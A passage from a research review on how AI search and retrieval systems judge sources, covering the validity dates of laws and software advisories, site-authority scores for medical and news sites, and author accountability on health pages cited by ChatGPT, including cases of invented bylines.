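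Larger models for measuring similarity did no better on the security advisories. None of the seven that Bacellar compared scored above 28.3%, and in one family the score fell as the models grew. Searching for text similar to a release note invented by a language model scored only 15.1%, because the invented note repeated the wording of the warning.

The results in the last column depend on links that were already in the advisory records. None of the 159 release notes contains the identifier of the flaw it fixes, so a program couldn't have used that number to match the notes to the warnings. Once the search had found the right warning, the second step was almost certain to succeed, and the 97.5% result equals the share of questions for which the search found that warning. The figure therefore measures how well keyword search finds warnings, not whether a system can discover which document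 cancels which.

Links added little on the court cases, and the difference between 89.3% and 92.6% could be chance. A court that overrules a decision normally cites it by name, so a keyword search for *Plessy v. Ferguson* also finds the decision that overruled it. When keyword search supplied the first step, following links scored 83.6%, which was worse than keyword search alone.

The questions about drug records name an illness instead of a drug, and several drugs treat the same illness, so the search often finds the wrong drug and follows its link to the wrong recall. Bacellar also treats every recall as cancelling the drug's approval. Recall notices are mostly about lots, contamination and sterility, and a recall of certain lots leaves the approval in force. A model that received such a notice and concluded that the drug was no longer approved would be wrong, even though the search had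 passed the test.

The same confusion can arise in software, where a package may have several flaws and a fix for each. Bacellar proves that a system given only each document's package and publication date can't guarantee more than a one-in-three chance of choosing the right chain of documents when three separate chains concern the same package. If the system also finds the original warning only 90% of the time, the guarantee falls to 0.9 × 1/3, or 30%. Choosing the newest document doesn't help, because the latest release may fix a different flaw.

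Better retrieval improved the answers. GPT-4o-mini wrongly said that a flaw was unpatched in 39.0% of cases with results from a similarity search, and in 16.4% when the system followed links. Errors remained even though the release note was in the results 97.5% of the time. The original warning was usually there too, and leaving it out, as the third step of the rule requires, might have prevented some of them. Every flaw in this test had a patch, so a model that always answered "patched" would have had a perfect score. The test therefore can't show whether following links makes a model more likely to call software safe when it isn't.

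The evidence so far comes from collections that Bacellar, the paper's only author, assembled, and the security test includes 2,000 invented warnings as filler. The data and scoring program are public, so others could repeat the tests with links that a system has to find itself.

### What a validity score would need

*Temporal Validity in Retrieval Memory* describes a store that keeps an effective date, end date and replacement for each fact. To handle Article 219, a score would need those three fields and the version that a page describes.

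| Field | Tax law | Software |
|---|---|---|
| Version | Which text of the article the page describes | Which release the code is for |
| Effective date | First day on which that text applies | Release that introduced the function |
| End date | Last day on which it applies | Release that removed the function, with any earlier deprecation noted |
| Replacement link | The next version of the article | The new function, such as `tf.cast` for `tf.to_float` |

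With these fields, a page is valid if the date in question falls between its effective date and its end date. For the accountant's question about 2018, the page with the 33⅓% rate passes and the page with 25% fails, but SourceBench's freshness scale would score the 25% page higher. When a page fails, the system can follow the replacement link forwards, or backwards if the question is about an earlier period.

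If someone asks about the corporate tax rate without giving a year, today's rate is a sensible default. For code, the relevant version is the one installed on the user's machine. A coding assistant can often find that version in the project's files, but a web search can't.

An empty end date may mean that the rule still applies or that nobody recorded when it ended. The score should distinguish these cases and label a page "in force" only if someone has checked it on a known date. The link to a replacement should also include how much is replaced. Otherwise readers could mistake a recall of one batch for the end of a drug's approval, or a fix for one flaw for a fix for all of them.

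Official sources don't always provide the fields. Légifrance does, and Cymbler and colleagues list Germany's official law site among similar services, but Prior and colleagues still had to use a private site for the old German texts. OSV.dev, a public database of software vulnerabilities, also had entries for only 23 of the 159 security flaws Bacellar looked up. A tutorial or a law firm's blog post will rarely have any of the four fields, but it often mentions an article number or a library release. A system could use that to find the official record and judge the page by the record's dates instead of the page's own.

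## Domain authority: limiting a medical search tool to guideline sites

Medical questions often have an official source, and a search tool can keep to that source instead of judging every page it finds. *Evaluating Web Retrieval–Assisted Large Language Models With and Without Whitelisting* (Masanneck, Epping and colleagues, 2025) tests this approach with 130 questions based on guidelines from the American Academy of Neurology. Half ask for a fact, and half describe a patient and ask what to do. The researchers put the questions to three versions of the search assistant Perplexity, first with the open web and then with only aan.com, the academy's site, and neurology.org, which carries its journals. For comparison, they used OpenEvidence, a tool for health professionals that searches only biomedical literature.

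Each system answered every question four times, which made 520 answers per setting. Two neurologists rated each answer correct, inaccurate or wrong without knowing which system had written it, and a third settled disagreements. "Inaccurate" answers were incomplete or had small errors that could mislead. "Wrong" answers included those that could harm a patient.

| System | Correct, open web | Correct, two sites only |
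|---|---|---|
| Sonar | 60.4% | 78.1% |
| Sonar-Pro | 79.8% | 87.7% |
| Sonar-Reasoning-Pro | 81.2% | 89.0% |
| OpenEvidence (own collection) | 82.5% | not applicable |

Sonar, the weakest version, improved most when its search was limited to guideline sites. It gave 92 more correct answers, and its wrong answers fell from 61 by about a third. The two stronger versions each gave 41 more correct answers, but their share of wrong answers hardly changed. For them, the limit mostly turned partly correct answers into fully correct ones, though a doctor would presumably worry more about wrong answers.

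Even in the best setting, 57 of the 520 answers were not fully correct. Finding the guideline doesn't guarantee that a model will apply it properly to a patient. In every Perplexity setting, the odds of a better rating were about two to four times as high for factual questions as for patient cases. In the team's earlier study of the same questions, *Evaluating base and retrieval augmented LLMs with document or online support*, one answer relied on a 2010 protocol for diagnosing brain death that no longer matched the academy's guidance, and another merged contradictory guidelines. A list of permitted sites may not prevent either error, because an old guideline and its replacement can be on the same site.

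### Questions written from the permitted sites

The academy publishes the guidelines behind these questions on the two permitted sites, and an answer counted as correct if it agreed with those guidelines. So the limit excluded unprofessional pages and also directed the search tool to the sites that held the answers.

Masanneck and colleagues acknowledge this problem but argue that source quality was the main cause of the gain, since OpenEvidence performed similarly with a much wider collection. Their figures fit that argument poorly. OpenEvidence never cites unprofessional sources, yet it scored only one to three percentage points above the stronger Perplexity versions on the open web, and five to seven points below those versions when they were limited to the two sites. We would expect this pattern if pointing the tool to the right site mattered more than removing bad ones. But OpenEvidence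 may also use a weaker model, so the comparison is inconclusive. A better test, which the researchers themselves suggest, would keep the academy's questions and limit the search to European neurology guidelines.

The models were also fairly weak by current standards. The team ran the Perplexity tests in March 2025, when two versions used Llama 3.3 and the third used DeepSeek-R1. Since the stronger versions gained less than half as much as Sonar, a current model would probably gain even less.

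### Five ways to score a site

The medical search tool is limited to a fixed list of two sites, whereas a category rule, such as SourceBench's automatic top score for .gov and .edu addresses, covers a whole type of institution.

Link-based measures treat a link as a vote. In PageRank, the measure Google built its search engine on, each page divides its score among the pages it links to, so a link from a prominent page is worth more than one from an obscure page. Moz's Domain Authority uses links to predict how well a whole site will rank in search results, and neither measure assesses whether the content is true.

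Expert ratings come closer to doing so. NewsGuard, whose journalists and editors rate news sites, scores each site out of 100 on nine criteria, which *Reliability Estimation of News Media Sources* (2024) lists. Not repeatedly publishing false content is worth 22 points, gathering and presenting information responsibly 18, and disclosing ownership and financing 7.5. Researchers often count a site as reliable if it scores at least 60, as *Current engagement with unreliable sites from web search driven by navigational search* does. A site that failed only the first two of these criteria would score 100 − 22 − 18 = 60 and just pass, even though it repeatedly published false content. Such a site would probably fail other criteria too, but a reader who sees only the total can't tell which criteria the site failed.

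The fifth method is an LLM judge. *DREAM* (Ben Avraham, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses one as part of a system for evaluating AI-written research reports. The judge gives each cited site a whole-number score from 1 to 10.

| Score | Level | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| 9–10 | Definitive authority | Government agencies, leading academic institutions |
| 7–8 | High authority | Established news organisations |
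| 4–6 | Moderate authority | General commercial sites |
| 1–3 | Low authority | Social media, unverified blogs |

A report's score is the average of the judge's ratings for the sites it cites, divided by ten. Each site counts once, however often the report cites it. If a report cites a government agency rated 9 twelve times and a blog rated 2 once, its score is (0.9 + 0.2) / 2 = 0.55.

The methods differ most in how they treat a site that nobody has assessed. Nearly all of them fail in the same way on a poor page on an authoritative site.

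| Method | Unknown site | Weak page on a strong site |
|---|---|---|
| List of permitted sites | Excluded | Accepted |
| List of blocked sites | Accepted | Accepted |
| Category rule | Top score if the address fits, otherwise no information | Top score |
| PageRank | Low until other pages link to it | Can be low, because each page has its own score |
| Moz's Domain Authority | Usually low | Same score as the rest of the site |
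| Expert ratings | No rating | Same rating as the rest of the site |
| LLM judge with DREAM's scale | A guess | Same score as the rest of the site |

*High level of correspondence across different news domain quality rating sets* (Lin, Lasser and colleagues, 2023) shows the danger of accepting unknown sites. One of the sources it compares was a list of unreliable sites, so the researchers gave every site on the list a 0 and every other site a 1. Because whatdoesitmean.com wasn't on the list, it got a 1, although professional fact-checkers had given it a 0.

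An LLM judge has the opposite problem, because DREAM's scale has no way to record that the judge doesn't recognize a site. The judge has to score an obscure site with little information besides its name. *LLMs left, right, and center* (2024) raised a similar concern when it asked GPT-4 to label the political bias of news sites from their addresses alone. It hypothesized that the model would do better on sites that appeared more often in its training data.

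### Does standing predict accuracy?

Counting links would be an easy substitute for checking facts if prominent sites were usually more accurate. *Knowledge-Based Trust* (2015), a Google study, examined this using 2.8 billion simple statements that Google's programs had extracted from more than two billion web pages. Each statement had a subject, a property and a value, such as Catherine Zeta-Jones, country of birth, Wales. The researchers built a statistical model to estimate how many of a site's statements were true. The model had to separate the site's own errors from those introduced when a program misread the page.

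For 2,000 randomly chosen sites, this accuracy score was almost unrelated to PageRank. The researchers then manually checked 100 sites with accuracy scores above 0.9 and judged 85 trustworthy. Only 20 of those 85 had a PageRank above 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. Of 15 celebrity gossip sites, 14 were in the top 15% by PageRank, but all 15 were in the bottom half for accuracy.

The gossip sites are weaker evidence than they seem because they came from a list of the most popular ones, which were almost certain to have many links. The method also covered only the 5.6 million sites, out of 26 million, that had at least five usable statements. Some of those statements were trivial, so a site about Hindi films could earn a good score by repeatedly stating that its films are in Hindi. The result therefore applies more to simple facts on the web of 2014 than to medical advice today, but it is a strong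 reason not to treat a link count as a measure of accuracy.

A page from a high-ranking site can also appear to support a false claim. To test fact-checking methods, Ben Avraham and colleagues collected 15 pairs of claims, one true and one false, each with a web page that appeared to support it. In one pair, the false claim that cracking your knuckles can cause arthritis came with a page from the US National Institutes of Health, and the true claim that it has no known harmful effects came with one from Houston Methodist, a hospital. DREAM's scale gives government agencies 9 or 10, so the false claim's source would have scored at least as high as the true claim's.

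The researchers gradually replaced the true claims with false ones. An existing method that only checks whether the cited page supports the claim kept giving scores of about 100%. DREAM's fact-checker searches the web for evidence on both sides, and its scores fell at almost the same rate as the share of true claims. Since the researchers chose the false claims to be misleading, the test doesn't show how often strong sites contain misleading claims. A site score would also have caught some of the false claims, such as the claim that humans and dinosaurs lived at the same time, which was sourced to the creationist site Answers in Genesis.

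In DREAM's results for three AI research systems, LangChain's system scored 85 out of 100 for the authority of its sources but only 45 for factual accuracy, while Smolagents scored 18 for authority and 58 for accuracy. This apparent trade-off is hard to interpret because the authority scores partly measure whether a system cites anything. The lowest score for a site is 1 out of 10, so a report with any citations should get at least 10 out of 100. Smolagents averaged 9.44 on one set of questions, which is possible only if reports without citations counted as zero.

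Smolagents' score rose from 9.44 to 60.72 when DeepSeek V3.2 replaced Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the judge, while LangChain's stayed at 86. The judges more likely differed in how many citations they found in Smolagents' reports than in how they rated the sites, because a difference in ratings should have changed LangChain's score too.

### How far the raters agree

Accuracy is hard to measure for a whole site, so researchers often compare different sets of ratings instead. Lin and colleagues compared six sets that together cover 11,520 news sites. Correlations between pairs of sets ranged from 0.32 to 0.86, and the researchers conclude that experts generally agree on which sites are better.

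Raters agree most easily about the best and worst sites. Everyone who rated Reuters and Infowars scored Reuters high and Infowars low. They agree less about Common Dreams, a progressive news site, which on a scale from 0 to 1 got 0.75 from Media Bias/Fact Check (MBFC), a website that rates news outlets, but 0.03 from the fact-checkers. Some of the agreement comes from shared data. One of the six sets appears to be the list that *From alternative conceptions of honesty to alternative facts* (2022) compiled from several sources, including MBFC, which is another of the six.

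The same 2022 paper compared its list with NewsGuard on 1,677 sites that both cover. Agreement was 0.84, where 1 is perfect and 0 is the level expected by chance. This is high, but the comparison used only two categories, reliable and unreliable, and sorting sites into these is easier than ranking hundreds of fairly good ones.

A system also cannot reuse a cut-off from one set of ratings on another. A cut-off of 0.60 would class 80% of the sites rated by the fact-checkers as low quality, but only 29% of those rated by the company Ad Fontes Media, because the two groups chose different sites and used different scales. Lin and colleagues warn that combining ratings would not remove a bias shared by all the raters. They add that a site rating can be unfair to good pages, since low-quality sites often republish articles from the Associated Press.

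Loru, Nudo and colleagues (2025), in *Decoding AI Judgment*, compared ratings from Gemini 1.5 Flash, GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.1 with those from NewsGuard and MBFC. They found that the models associated credibility with particular features of language. A model that relies on such features might overrate a site that publishes false claims in the sober style of a news agency. Close agreement with MBFC would also be hard to interpret, because MBFC publishes its ratings online and a model may be reproducing them from its training data.

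### Two audits of cited sites

Ratings like these are the usual tool for checking which sites AI systems cite. In *Source Coverage and Citation Bias in LLM-based vs. Traditional Search Engines*, Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2025) ran 55,936 queries through six AI search systems and two traditional search engines, Google and Bing. Of the sites found, 37% appeared only in AI answers and 38% appeared in both AI answers and traditional results. On average, an AI answer linked to 4.3 pages, while the first page of traditional results linked to 10.3.

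The AI systems chose different sites from the search engines, but those sites were not measurably more credible. Using MBFC's ratings, Zhang and colleagues found that four of the six AI systems scored between Google and Bing, while Gemini scored lowest of all. Bing scored highest, but 28% of its rated results linked to bing.com itself.

MBFC's low coverage severely limits this finding. It had ratings for only 9% of Bing's sites, 18% of Google's and 16% to 29% of the AI systems'. Many of the sites that only AI answers cited must therefore have had no rating, so the study doesn't show whether they were good or bad. Wikipedia alone accounted for about a third of all rated results, and its score in the study corresponds to 5, the middle of MBFC's ten-point scale. Gemini took 41% of its rated citations from Wikipedia, so its poor result depends heavily on MBFC's rating of that site. The queries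 came mostly from trending topics in the United States, many of them about entertainment and sport, so the results may have little bearing on health or law.

In *Assessing Web Search Credibility and Response Groundedness in Chat Assistants*, Vykopal, Pikuliak and colleagues (2025) used harder material, 100 claims that fact-checkers had debunked, on health, climate change, US politics, the war in Ukraine and local issues. For each claim, they wrote three prompts from someone who wants to check it and three from someone who believes it, then entered them in the assistants' ordinary web interfaces.

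| Assistant | Credible sources | Low-credibility sources | Sources per conversation | Conversations citing a disinformation site |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 86.3% | 0.7% | 6 | 3.5% |
| Qwen Chat | 80.0% | 1.1% | 8 | 4% |
| GPT-4o | 75.2% | 2.3% | 14 | 14% |
| GPT-5 | 71.4% | 2.0% | 20 | 15% |

Low-credibility sources were rare for all four assistants, but a long list of sources can still include one, and about one GPT-5 conversation in seven cited a disinformation site. GPT-4o did worst on the war in Ukraine, where 4.6% of its sources had low credibility. Across the four assistants, about three quarters of the disinformation citations on that topic led to outlets linked to Russian propaganda. GPT-4o's overall share of low-credibility sources rose from 1.8% to 2.7% when the prompts came from a believer, but the difference could be chance.

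These percentages exclude unrated sites, which Qwen Chat cited more often than any other assistant did. They are probably also better than they would be for ordinary questions, because every claim already had a fact-checking article, and fact-checking sites supplied between 16% and 35% of each assistant's citations. A rumour that nobody has investigated yet would have no such article to cite.

GPT-5 switched automatically to a slower "thinking" mode in only 58 of 600 conversations. In those, 85.8% of its rated sources were credible, compared with 69.8% in the others. Because the mode wasn't assigned independently of the topic, easier topics may explain part of the difference, but sources were more credible in thinking mode on all five topics.

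### When a weak source gets through

A low-credibility page does less damage if the model gives it less weight because of its source. Vykopal and colleagues found a sign that Qwen Chat doesn't do this. When one of its answers cited at least one low-credibility site, about 60% of the factual statements in the answer rested on such sites. That figure comes from an LLM judge whose results were not entirely consistent. On health claims, the judge found support in credible sources for 80.8% of Qwen Chat's statements but support in any source for only 77.3%, although the first figure can't be higher than the second.

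In the neurology experiment, Sonar's odds of a better rating were half as high when it cited at least one unprofessional source, with or without the search limit, as when it cited none. Its odds were roughly twice as high when it cited the academy or its journals. For Sonar-Reasoning-Pro, neither kind of source made a statistically significant difference. Perhaps the stronger model was better at filtering out weak pages, or could answer more of the questions without them. Hard questions could also lead to both poor sources and poor answers, in which case the sources wouldn't be the cause.

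To separate these explanations, an experimenter would have to give a model two contradictory passages, attribute one to a medical academy and the other to an unknown blog, and then swap the names without changing the text. Marioriyad and colleagues swapped dates in the same way. If the model's answer followed the academy's name, the name would be the cause. But this preference would help only when the academy is right, because a model that always followed the more famous site would repeat that site's mistakes.

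### Small sites and lists that depend on the question

A strict authority filter excludes good small sites. Of the 85 trustworthy sites in the Google study, 65 had a PageRank of 0.5 or less, so a filter at that level would have removed three quarters of them. Expert ratings leave out many more because they concentrate on news. The best page about a rare disease or an unusual error message may be on a site that few other sites link to.

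One reply is that a site's authority should depend on the question. The American Academy of Neurology is an excellent source on epilepsy but has no special authority on housing law. Masanneck and colleagues propose that a small model first choose the permitted sites, based on the medical field, the type of question and who is asking, and that a second model then search only those. Baidu's AI search also uses a formula that weights authority according to the question.

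This would solve the problem of treating a site as an authority outside its field. It would help a small site only if the first model can name it, and a model that chooses from memory will tend to name famous sites. The system could also search the open web when the permitted sites don't answer the question, but that would let some weak pages back in, and the system would need to choose between pages using something other than the site's standing. A neurologist's personal website wouldn't be on any of these lists, even though it might take only a minute to check her name and hospital post.

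## Author accountability: 615 health pages cited by ChatGPT

Most of the health pages that ChatGPT cites don't give a doctor's name and hospital post, which are easy to check. Jacques, Datuowei and colleagues (2026), in *Authority Signals in AI Cited Health Sources*, drew 100 questions at random from a set of 3,173 that Google researchers had compiled from search suggestions. On January 11, 2026, one of the team entered each question into ChatGPT 5.2 Pro in a separate chat and asked for sources with links. Three of the 618 links didn't work, leaving 615 cited pages. A program that used Anthropic's Claude then recorded who published each page, whether it named an author, and whether it stated that someone had medically reviewed the text.

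| Publisher | Pages | Share of all pages | Pages that state a medical review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospitals and other medical institutions | 188 | 30.6% | 49.5% |
| Government | 119 | 19.3% | 13.4% |
| Commercial health sites | 76 | 12.4% | 71.1% |
| Professional practices | 73 | 11.9% | 4.1% |
| Wikipedia | 66 | 10.7% | 1.5% |
| Professional associations | 53 | 8.6% | not reported |
| Peer-reviewed journals | 35 | 5.7% | 11.4% |
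| News media | 5 | 0.8% | not reported |

Jacques and colleagues count every group except commercial sites and practices as established institutions, and 75.7% of the pages came from these institutions. The figure includes Wikipedia, where almost anyone can edit an article, and would be 65% without it. Ten organisations supplied more than half of the citations, and Wikipedia, the Mayo Clinic and the Cleveland Clinic each supplied about a tenth.

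Of the 615 pages, 398 (64.7%) showed no author's name, 174 (28.3%) gave only a name, and 43 (7.0%) gave a name with credentials. The 1997 *JAMA* benchmark for authorship requires both, so 93% of these pages would fail it.

Statements of medical review were missing from 70.4% of the pages and were most common on commercial sites. This doesn't mean commercial sites review their pages more carefully, because journal articles normally go through peer review and hardly need to say so. A score that rewarded such statements would tend to put WebMD ahead of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Rewarding references would cause a similar problem, since every Wikipedia article listed some but only 13.3% of the pages from medical institutions did. Jacques and colleagues suggest that commercial sites display these signals to make up for their lack of institutional backing, which seems plausible.

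### What a missing byline means

The study doesn't break down authorship by type of publisher, but its totals set a lower limit on how many unsigned pages came from established institutions. Commercial sites and practices supplied 149 pages. Even if all of those were unsigned, the other 249 unsigned pages must have come from hospitals, government agencies, Wikipedia or similar bodies, which makes at least 63% of the unsigned pages institutional.

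Suppose a national health agency publishes an unsigned leaflet on iron deficiency, and a blog that names neither its writer nor its owner publishes a post on the same subject. Nobody is accountable for the post. The agency is accountable for the leaflet, which several people there may have written and checked, so a reader who finds a mistake knows where to complain.

SourceBench's author scale gives a 2 to a page with no author "where expected", but has no level for a page where readers don't expect one. One of the worked examples that Jin and colleagues give their judge suggests a way around this. It is a page of software documentation from the Apache Foundation, and it gets a 4 with the foundation itself as the author. The two iron-deficiency pages could therefore score as follows:

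| Rule for a missing byline | Agency's leaflet | Anonymous post |
|---|---|---|
| A page without a named person gets a 2 | 2 | 2 |
| A reputable organisation can count as the author | 4 | 2 |

Unlike the first rule, the second distinguishes between these two very different pages, and it would greatly change the average score of the 615 health pages. If a name with credentials earns a 5, a name alone a 4 and every unsigned page a 2, the average is 2.8. If unsigned pages from established institutions get a 4 instead, the average is between 3.6 and 4.1, depending on how many of the unsigned pages those institutions published. The choice of rule therefore changes the average by at least 0.8 points, whereas the best and worst of the twelve systems that Jin and colleagues ranked were only 0.54 points apart on this scale.

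The second rule is fairer, but it makes the author score depend on the institution's reputation, which domain authority already measures.

One way to keep the accountability and authority scores separate is to base accountability on who is responsible for the page, regardless of how well known they are. A small charity that publishes under its own name, identifies a responsible editor and corrects its mistakes would score well on accountability even if few other sites link to it.

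An organisation's name can also hide how it produced a page. Bauder (2023), in *Sports Illustrated found publishing AI generated stories, photos and authors*, reports that the technology site CNET credited explanatory articles on personal finance to "CNET Money Staff", and that readers learned software had helped write them only if they clicked on the byline. CNET had published 77 machine-generated stories, several of which needed corrections. On Jin and colleagues' scale, that byline would score 3 if the judge treated it as a "Team" and 4 if the judge treated it as a reputable group.

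### Weak points in the health study

Jacques and colleagues used a program to code the pages and don't report comparing its codes with human ones. Two people filled in fields that the program had left empty, and a second program checked the results, but it applied the same definitions and could repeat the first program's mistakes. So we don't know how often the coding missed a byline.

The dates are harder to use because the study groups undated pages with those from before 2020. This group makes up 40.7% of the total, but the figure can't show how much old material ChatGPT cited. An undated hospital page revised last month would be counted with an article from 2009.

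The researchers also used site strength to decide some of the categories. When they couldn't tell whether a site was a commercial health site or a professional practice, they classed it as a practice if its Moz Domain Authority was 45 or less. That rule partly explains the low scores they report for practices. Other classifications also look odd. The commercial group contains both the *MSD Manuals*, a medical reference work, and the mouthwash brand Listerine. Plastic Surgery Utrecht, with a Domain Authority of 5, counts as a professional association and therefore as an established institution.

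The study's largest gap is its lack of a comparison group. Jacques and colleagues conclude that institutional standing dominates and authorship is secondary, but they looked only at pages that ChatGPT cited. If the pages it didn't cite were unsigned just as often, the missing names aren't evidence of how it chooses sources. The team also didn't check whether the pages were accurate, so the study can't show whether signed pages were better.

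### Can a language model apply an editor's criteria?

Professional raters judge news sites by bylines and ownership, but also by criteria that require reading the articles. Pratelli, Bianchi and colleagues tested whether GPT-4o could take over some of this work in *Evaluation of Reliability Criteria for News Publishers with Large Language Models* (Web Science conference, 2025). They took most of the criteria from the Global Disinformation Index, an organisation that assesses news sites, and used 352 articles from 34 Italian publishers. Two of three human annotators judged each article without seeing its publisher's or author's name.

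The researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for lucky matches:

kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

If the model and the experts agree on 85% of articles and chance alone would produce 50%, kappa is 0.35 / 0.50 = 0.70.

| Criterion | Kappa, first prompt | Kappa, two answer options instead of four |
|---|---|---|
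| Attacks on a person or group | 0.71 | not applicable |
| Type of article (news, opinion, satire and so on) | above 0.40 | not applicable |
| Summary of the facts at the start | 0.40 | not applicable |
| Accuracy of the headline | below 0.40 | not applicable |
| Bias | 0.21 | 0.48 |
| Sensational language | 0.17 | 0.55 |

By the standard Pratelli and colleagues adopt, 0.60 to 0.79 is moderate agreement and 0.40 to 0.59 is weak, so even the best result is only moderate. The figures also exclude articles on which the human annotators disagreed, and those articles were presumably harder. The improvement in the last two rows may come from merging steps of the four-step scale rather than from GPT-4o assessing the articles better. Most of its errors on that scale were one step away from the human answer, and merging steps removes many of these. GPT-4o tended to find more bias and sensationalism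 than the experts did.

The study did not test the two criteria closest to author accountability, bylines and ownership. It excluded bylines as trivial to evaluate, since a simple program can extract them, and ownership because articles rarely contain the necessary information. Checking whether a page names an author is indeed trivial, but confirming that the author is a real person with the stated qualifications is much harder and, like ownership, requires information from outside the page.

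Models seem to consider disclosure when they judge sources. *The simulation of judgment in LLMs* (2025) found that when Gemini and GPT models chose their own criteria for judging news outlets, transparency and bias were among the criteria they evaluated most often. But a publisher can supply a name, portrait and biography for an author who doesn't exist.

### Invented authors

In November 2023 the news site Futurism reported that *Sports Illustrated* had published product reviews by writers who didn't appear to exist. One of them, Drew Ortiz, had a profile on the magazine's site that described a life spent largely outdoors. According to the passage quoted in *Sports Illustrated Published Painfully Bad Articles by Fake AI-Generated Writers* (2023), on the technology blog Daring Fireball, Ortiz had no social media presence and no publishing history elsewhere, and a website that sells AI-generated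 headshots was selling his portrait.

*Sports Illustrated* told the Associated Press that an outside company, AdVon Commerce, had supplied the articles and had its writers use a pen name. Bauder reports that the magazine removed them and ended the partnership. It denied that AI had written the articles, but an unnamed person at the magazine had told Futurism that AI produced some of the content.

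Before the report, an Ortiz review would probably have earned at least a 4 on SourceBench's author scale, and perhaps a 5 if the judge accepted the biography. Afterwards it deserved a 1. This correction would lower the page's total score by six to eight points out of 100, even though the page's text had not changed and all the evidence against Ortiz was on other sites.

The human check on SourceBench's judge probably wouldn't reveal this kind of error, because the two graduate students who scored the pages may also have relied on what the page displayed. Their author scores differed from the judge's by an average of only 0.44 of a point.

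Later cases were harder to spot. *Wired and Business Insider remove 'AI-written' freelance articles* (Tobitt, 2025) reports that both publications removed articles by a freelancer called Margaux Blanchard. The *Wired* article was about couples who marry in online spaces such as Minecraft, and it quoted several people who don't appear to exist. A request for an unusual method of payment gave the writer away, according to Tobitt's follow-up, *Wired says 'AI-written' story did not have 'proper fact-check process'*. A suspicious editor then ran the text through two AI-detection tools, and both rated it as likely human, according to MediaPost's *'Wired' And 'Business Insider' Take Down AI-Generated Articles*.

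That is a reason to be cautious about another figure from the health study. Jacques and colleagues ran the cited pages through a detection tool, which could classify only about half of them. It labelled 22.6% of the pages it could classify as AI-derived. The true share could be higher or lower.

An impostor can also use a real person's name and record. In June 2026 *Science* published an article on how the heartbeat affects the brain under the name of Caroline Williams, an established British freelance journalist. According to Columbia Journalism Review's *Fake Caroline*, someone else had taken her name, claimed her past articles, and dealt with the editors and the interviewed scientists only by email. *Science* removed the article three months later. Anyone who had looked up the author would have found a real science journalist with a long list of publications. The article was accurate,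 so a false byline doesn't prove that the content is wrong, but it does mean that the person named can't answer for it.

The same tricks occur in health marketing. *The doctors weren’t real. The €400 million business was* (Silverman, 2026) reports that an investigation by the news site Indicator and its partners found more than 70 fake doctors and health experts promoting diet and health apps. The investigators traced them to a Lithuanian company, Kilo grupė, and also found real physicians whose names were used without their consent. Only 7% of the pages in the ChatGPT study gave a name with credentials, and a score that strongly favoured those pages would give marketers a reason to invent more doctors.

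### Leaving the page to check it

In *Lateral Reading and the Nature of Expertise* (2019), Sam Wineburg and Sarah McGrew, education researchers who worked together at Stanford University, observed how 10 professional fact-checkers, 10 historians with doctorates and 25 Stanford undergraduates evaluated unfamiliar live websites.

One task was to compare an article on bullying from the American Academy of Pediatrics with one from the American College of Pediatricians. The Academy, the main professional body for US paediatricians, has tens of thousands of members. The College is a far smaller group that broke away in 2002 after the Academy supported adoption by same-sex couples, but its name sounds just as official and its site looked professional. Every fact-checker judged the Academy more reliable. The historians were often undecided, and most of the students preferred the College.

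The fact-checkers reached better-supported conclusions in a fraction of the time because they left the page quickly. After a brief scan, they opened new browser tabs to see what other sources had written about the organisation, a method Wineburg and McGrew call lateral reading. The historians and students mostly stayed on the site and read it closely, and features such as the logo and domain name often misled them.

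The experiment included only ten fact-checkers, and the researchers chose tasks in which appearances were misleading, so it can't show how often a page's appearance is misleading on the web in general. It does show that careful reading isn't enough when a page is designed to look credible, even for people with years of training in evaluating documents.

SourceBench's judge is in the same position as the students. It works from the page's text and metadata and runs no searches of its own, though Jin and colleagues call it a "digital forensic auditor" in its instructions.

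### What an automatic check would look up

An automatic version of lateral reading would extract the author's and publisher's names from the page, then search for them elsewhere. Each of the press cases involves something it could look up.

| Question | Whom it would help to expose | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Has the author published or worked anywhere else? | Drew Ortiz | New writers have no record, and an invented one can acquire a record |
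| Does the portrait appear elsewhere? | Drew Ortiz | A newly generated face appears nowhere else |
| Does a professional register or employer confirm the credentials? | Invented doctors | A site can use a real doctor's name without permission |
| Does the author acknowledge this particular page? | The false Caroline Williams | Many authors keep no public list of their work |
| Who owns the site, and since when? | A buyer trading on an old site's reputation | Owners can hide behind other companies |
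| How do independent sources describe the organisation? | The American College of Pediatricians | Nobody has written about most small sites |

The question about ownership needs a date because a site can keep its name and reputation after a sale. *How Three Brothers Built an AI Slop Empire* (Harrison Dupré and Christian, 2026) describes a company that buys established online publications and fills them with AI-generated articles, some under the names of fake writers. An author's page on such a site may look like a long-standing journalist's profile.

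The program would also have to avoid counting every mention of a name as confirmation. Waugh (2026) investigated four cryptocurrency writers in *Tech websites remove articles after failing to verify journalists exist*, an article for the trade publication Press Gazette. One of them, Sadie Ann Williamson, had dozens of articles on sites including *Entrepreneur*, VentureBeat and *Information Age*. A search for her name would have returned many results, but each site might have relied on what the writer had supplied.

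Waugh looked for independent evidence. Williamson's profile named a consulting company in New Zealand, but its address was in a retail area, Google Maps didn't list the company there, and nobody answered messages. None of the publications that had run the four writers' work could confirm their credentials. *Press Gazette finds four more crypto writers it cannot verify exist* (Rijo, 2026) reports that two agencies denied employing them. This doesn't prove that the writers are invented.

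So the check needs at least three results: confirmed, unconfirmed and contradicted. Only "contradicted" should get the score of 1 that SourceBench reserves for fake personas. Treating "unconfirmed" as a sign of deception would be unfair to people at the start of their careers. Brendan Maher, an editor at *Nature* who also received a pitch from the false Caroline Williams, told Columbia Journalism Review that he now has to mistrust anyone new who approaches him, and that this hurts junior people most. A program that applied the same suspicion to every page on the web would hurt many more of them.

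Anthropic charges one cent per search, so five searches for each of the six pages an answer might cite would cost 30 cents, plus the cost of reading the results. That is too much for a question about a film's release date but reasonable for one about a drug. The system could also store and reuse its findings, since a few large publishers supply many of the citations on health.

For an unsigned page, the program would skip the first four questions and check the publisher. It could confirm in one search that the iron-deficiency leaflet is on the health agency's official site, and the agency would then count as the accountable author. For the anonymous blog, the program could search only for the blog's name. If that search doesn't identify an owner, the page should keep its score of 2.

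## Layout clarity: measuring advertisements and clutter

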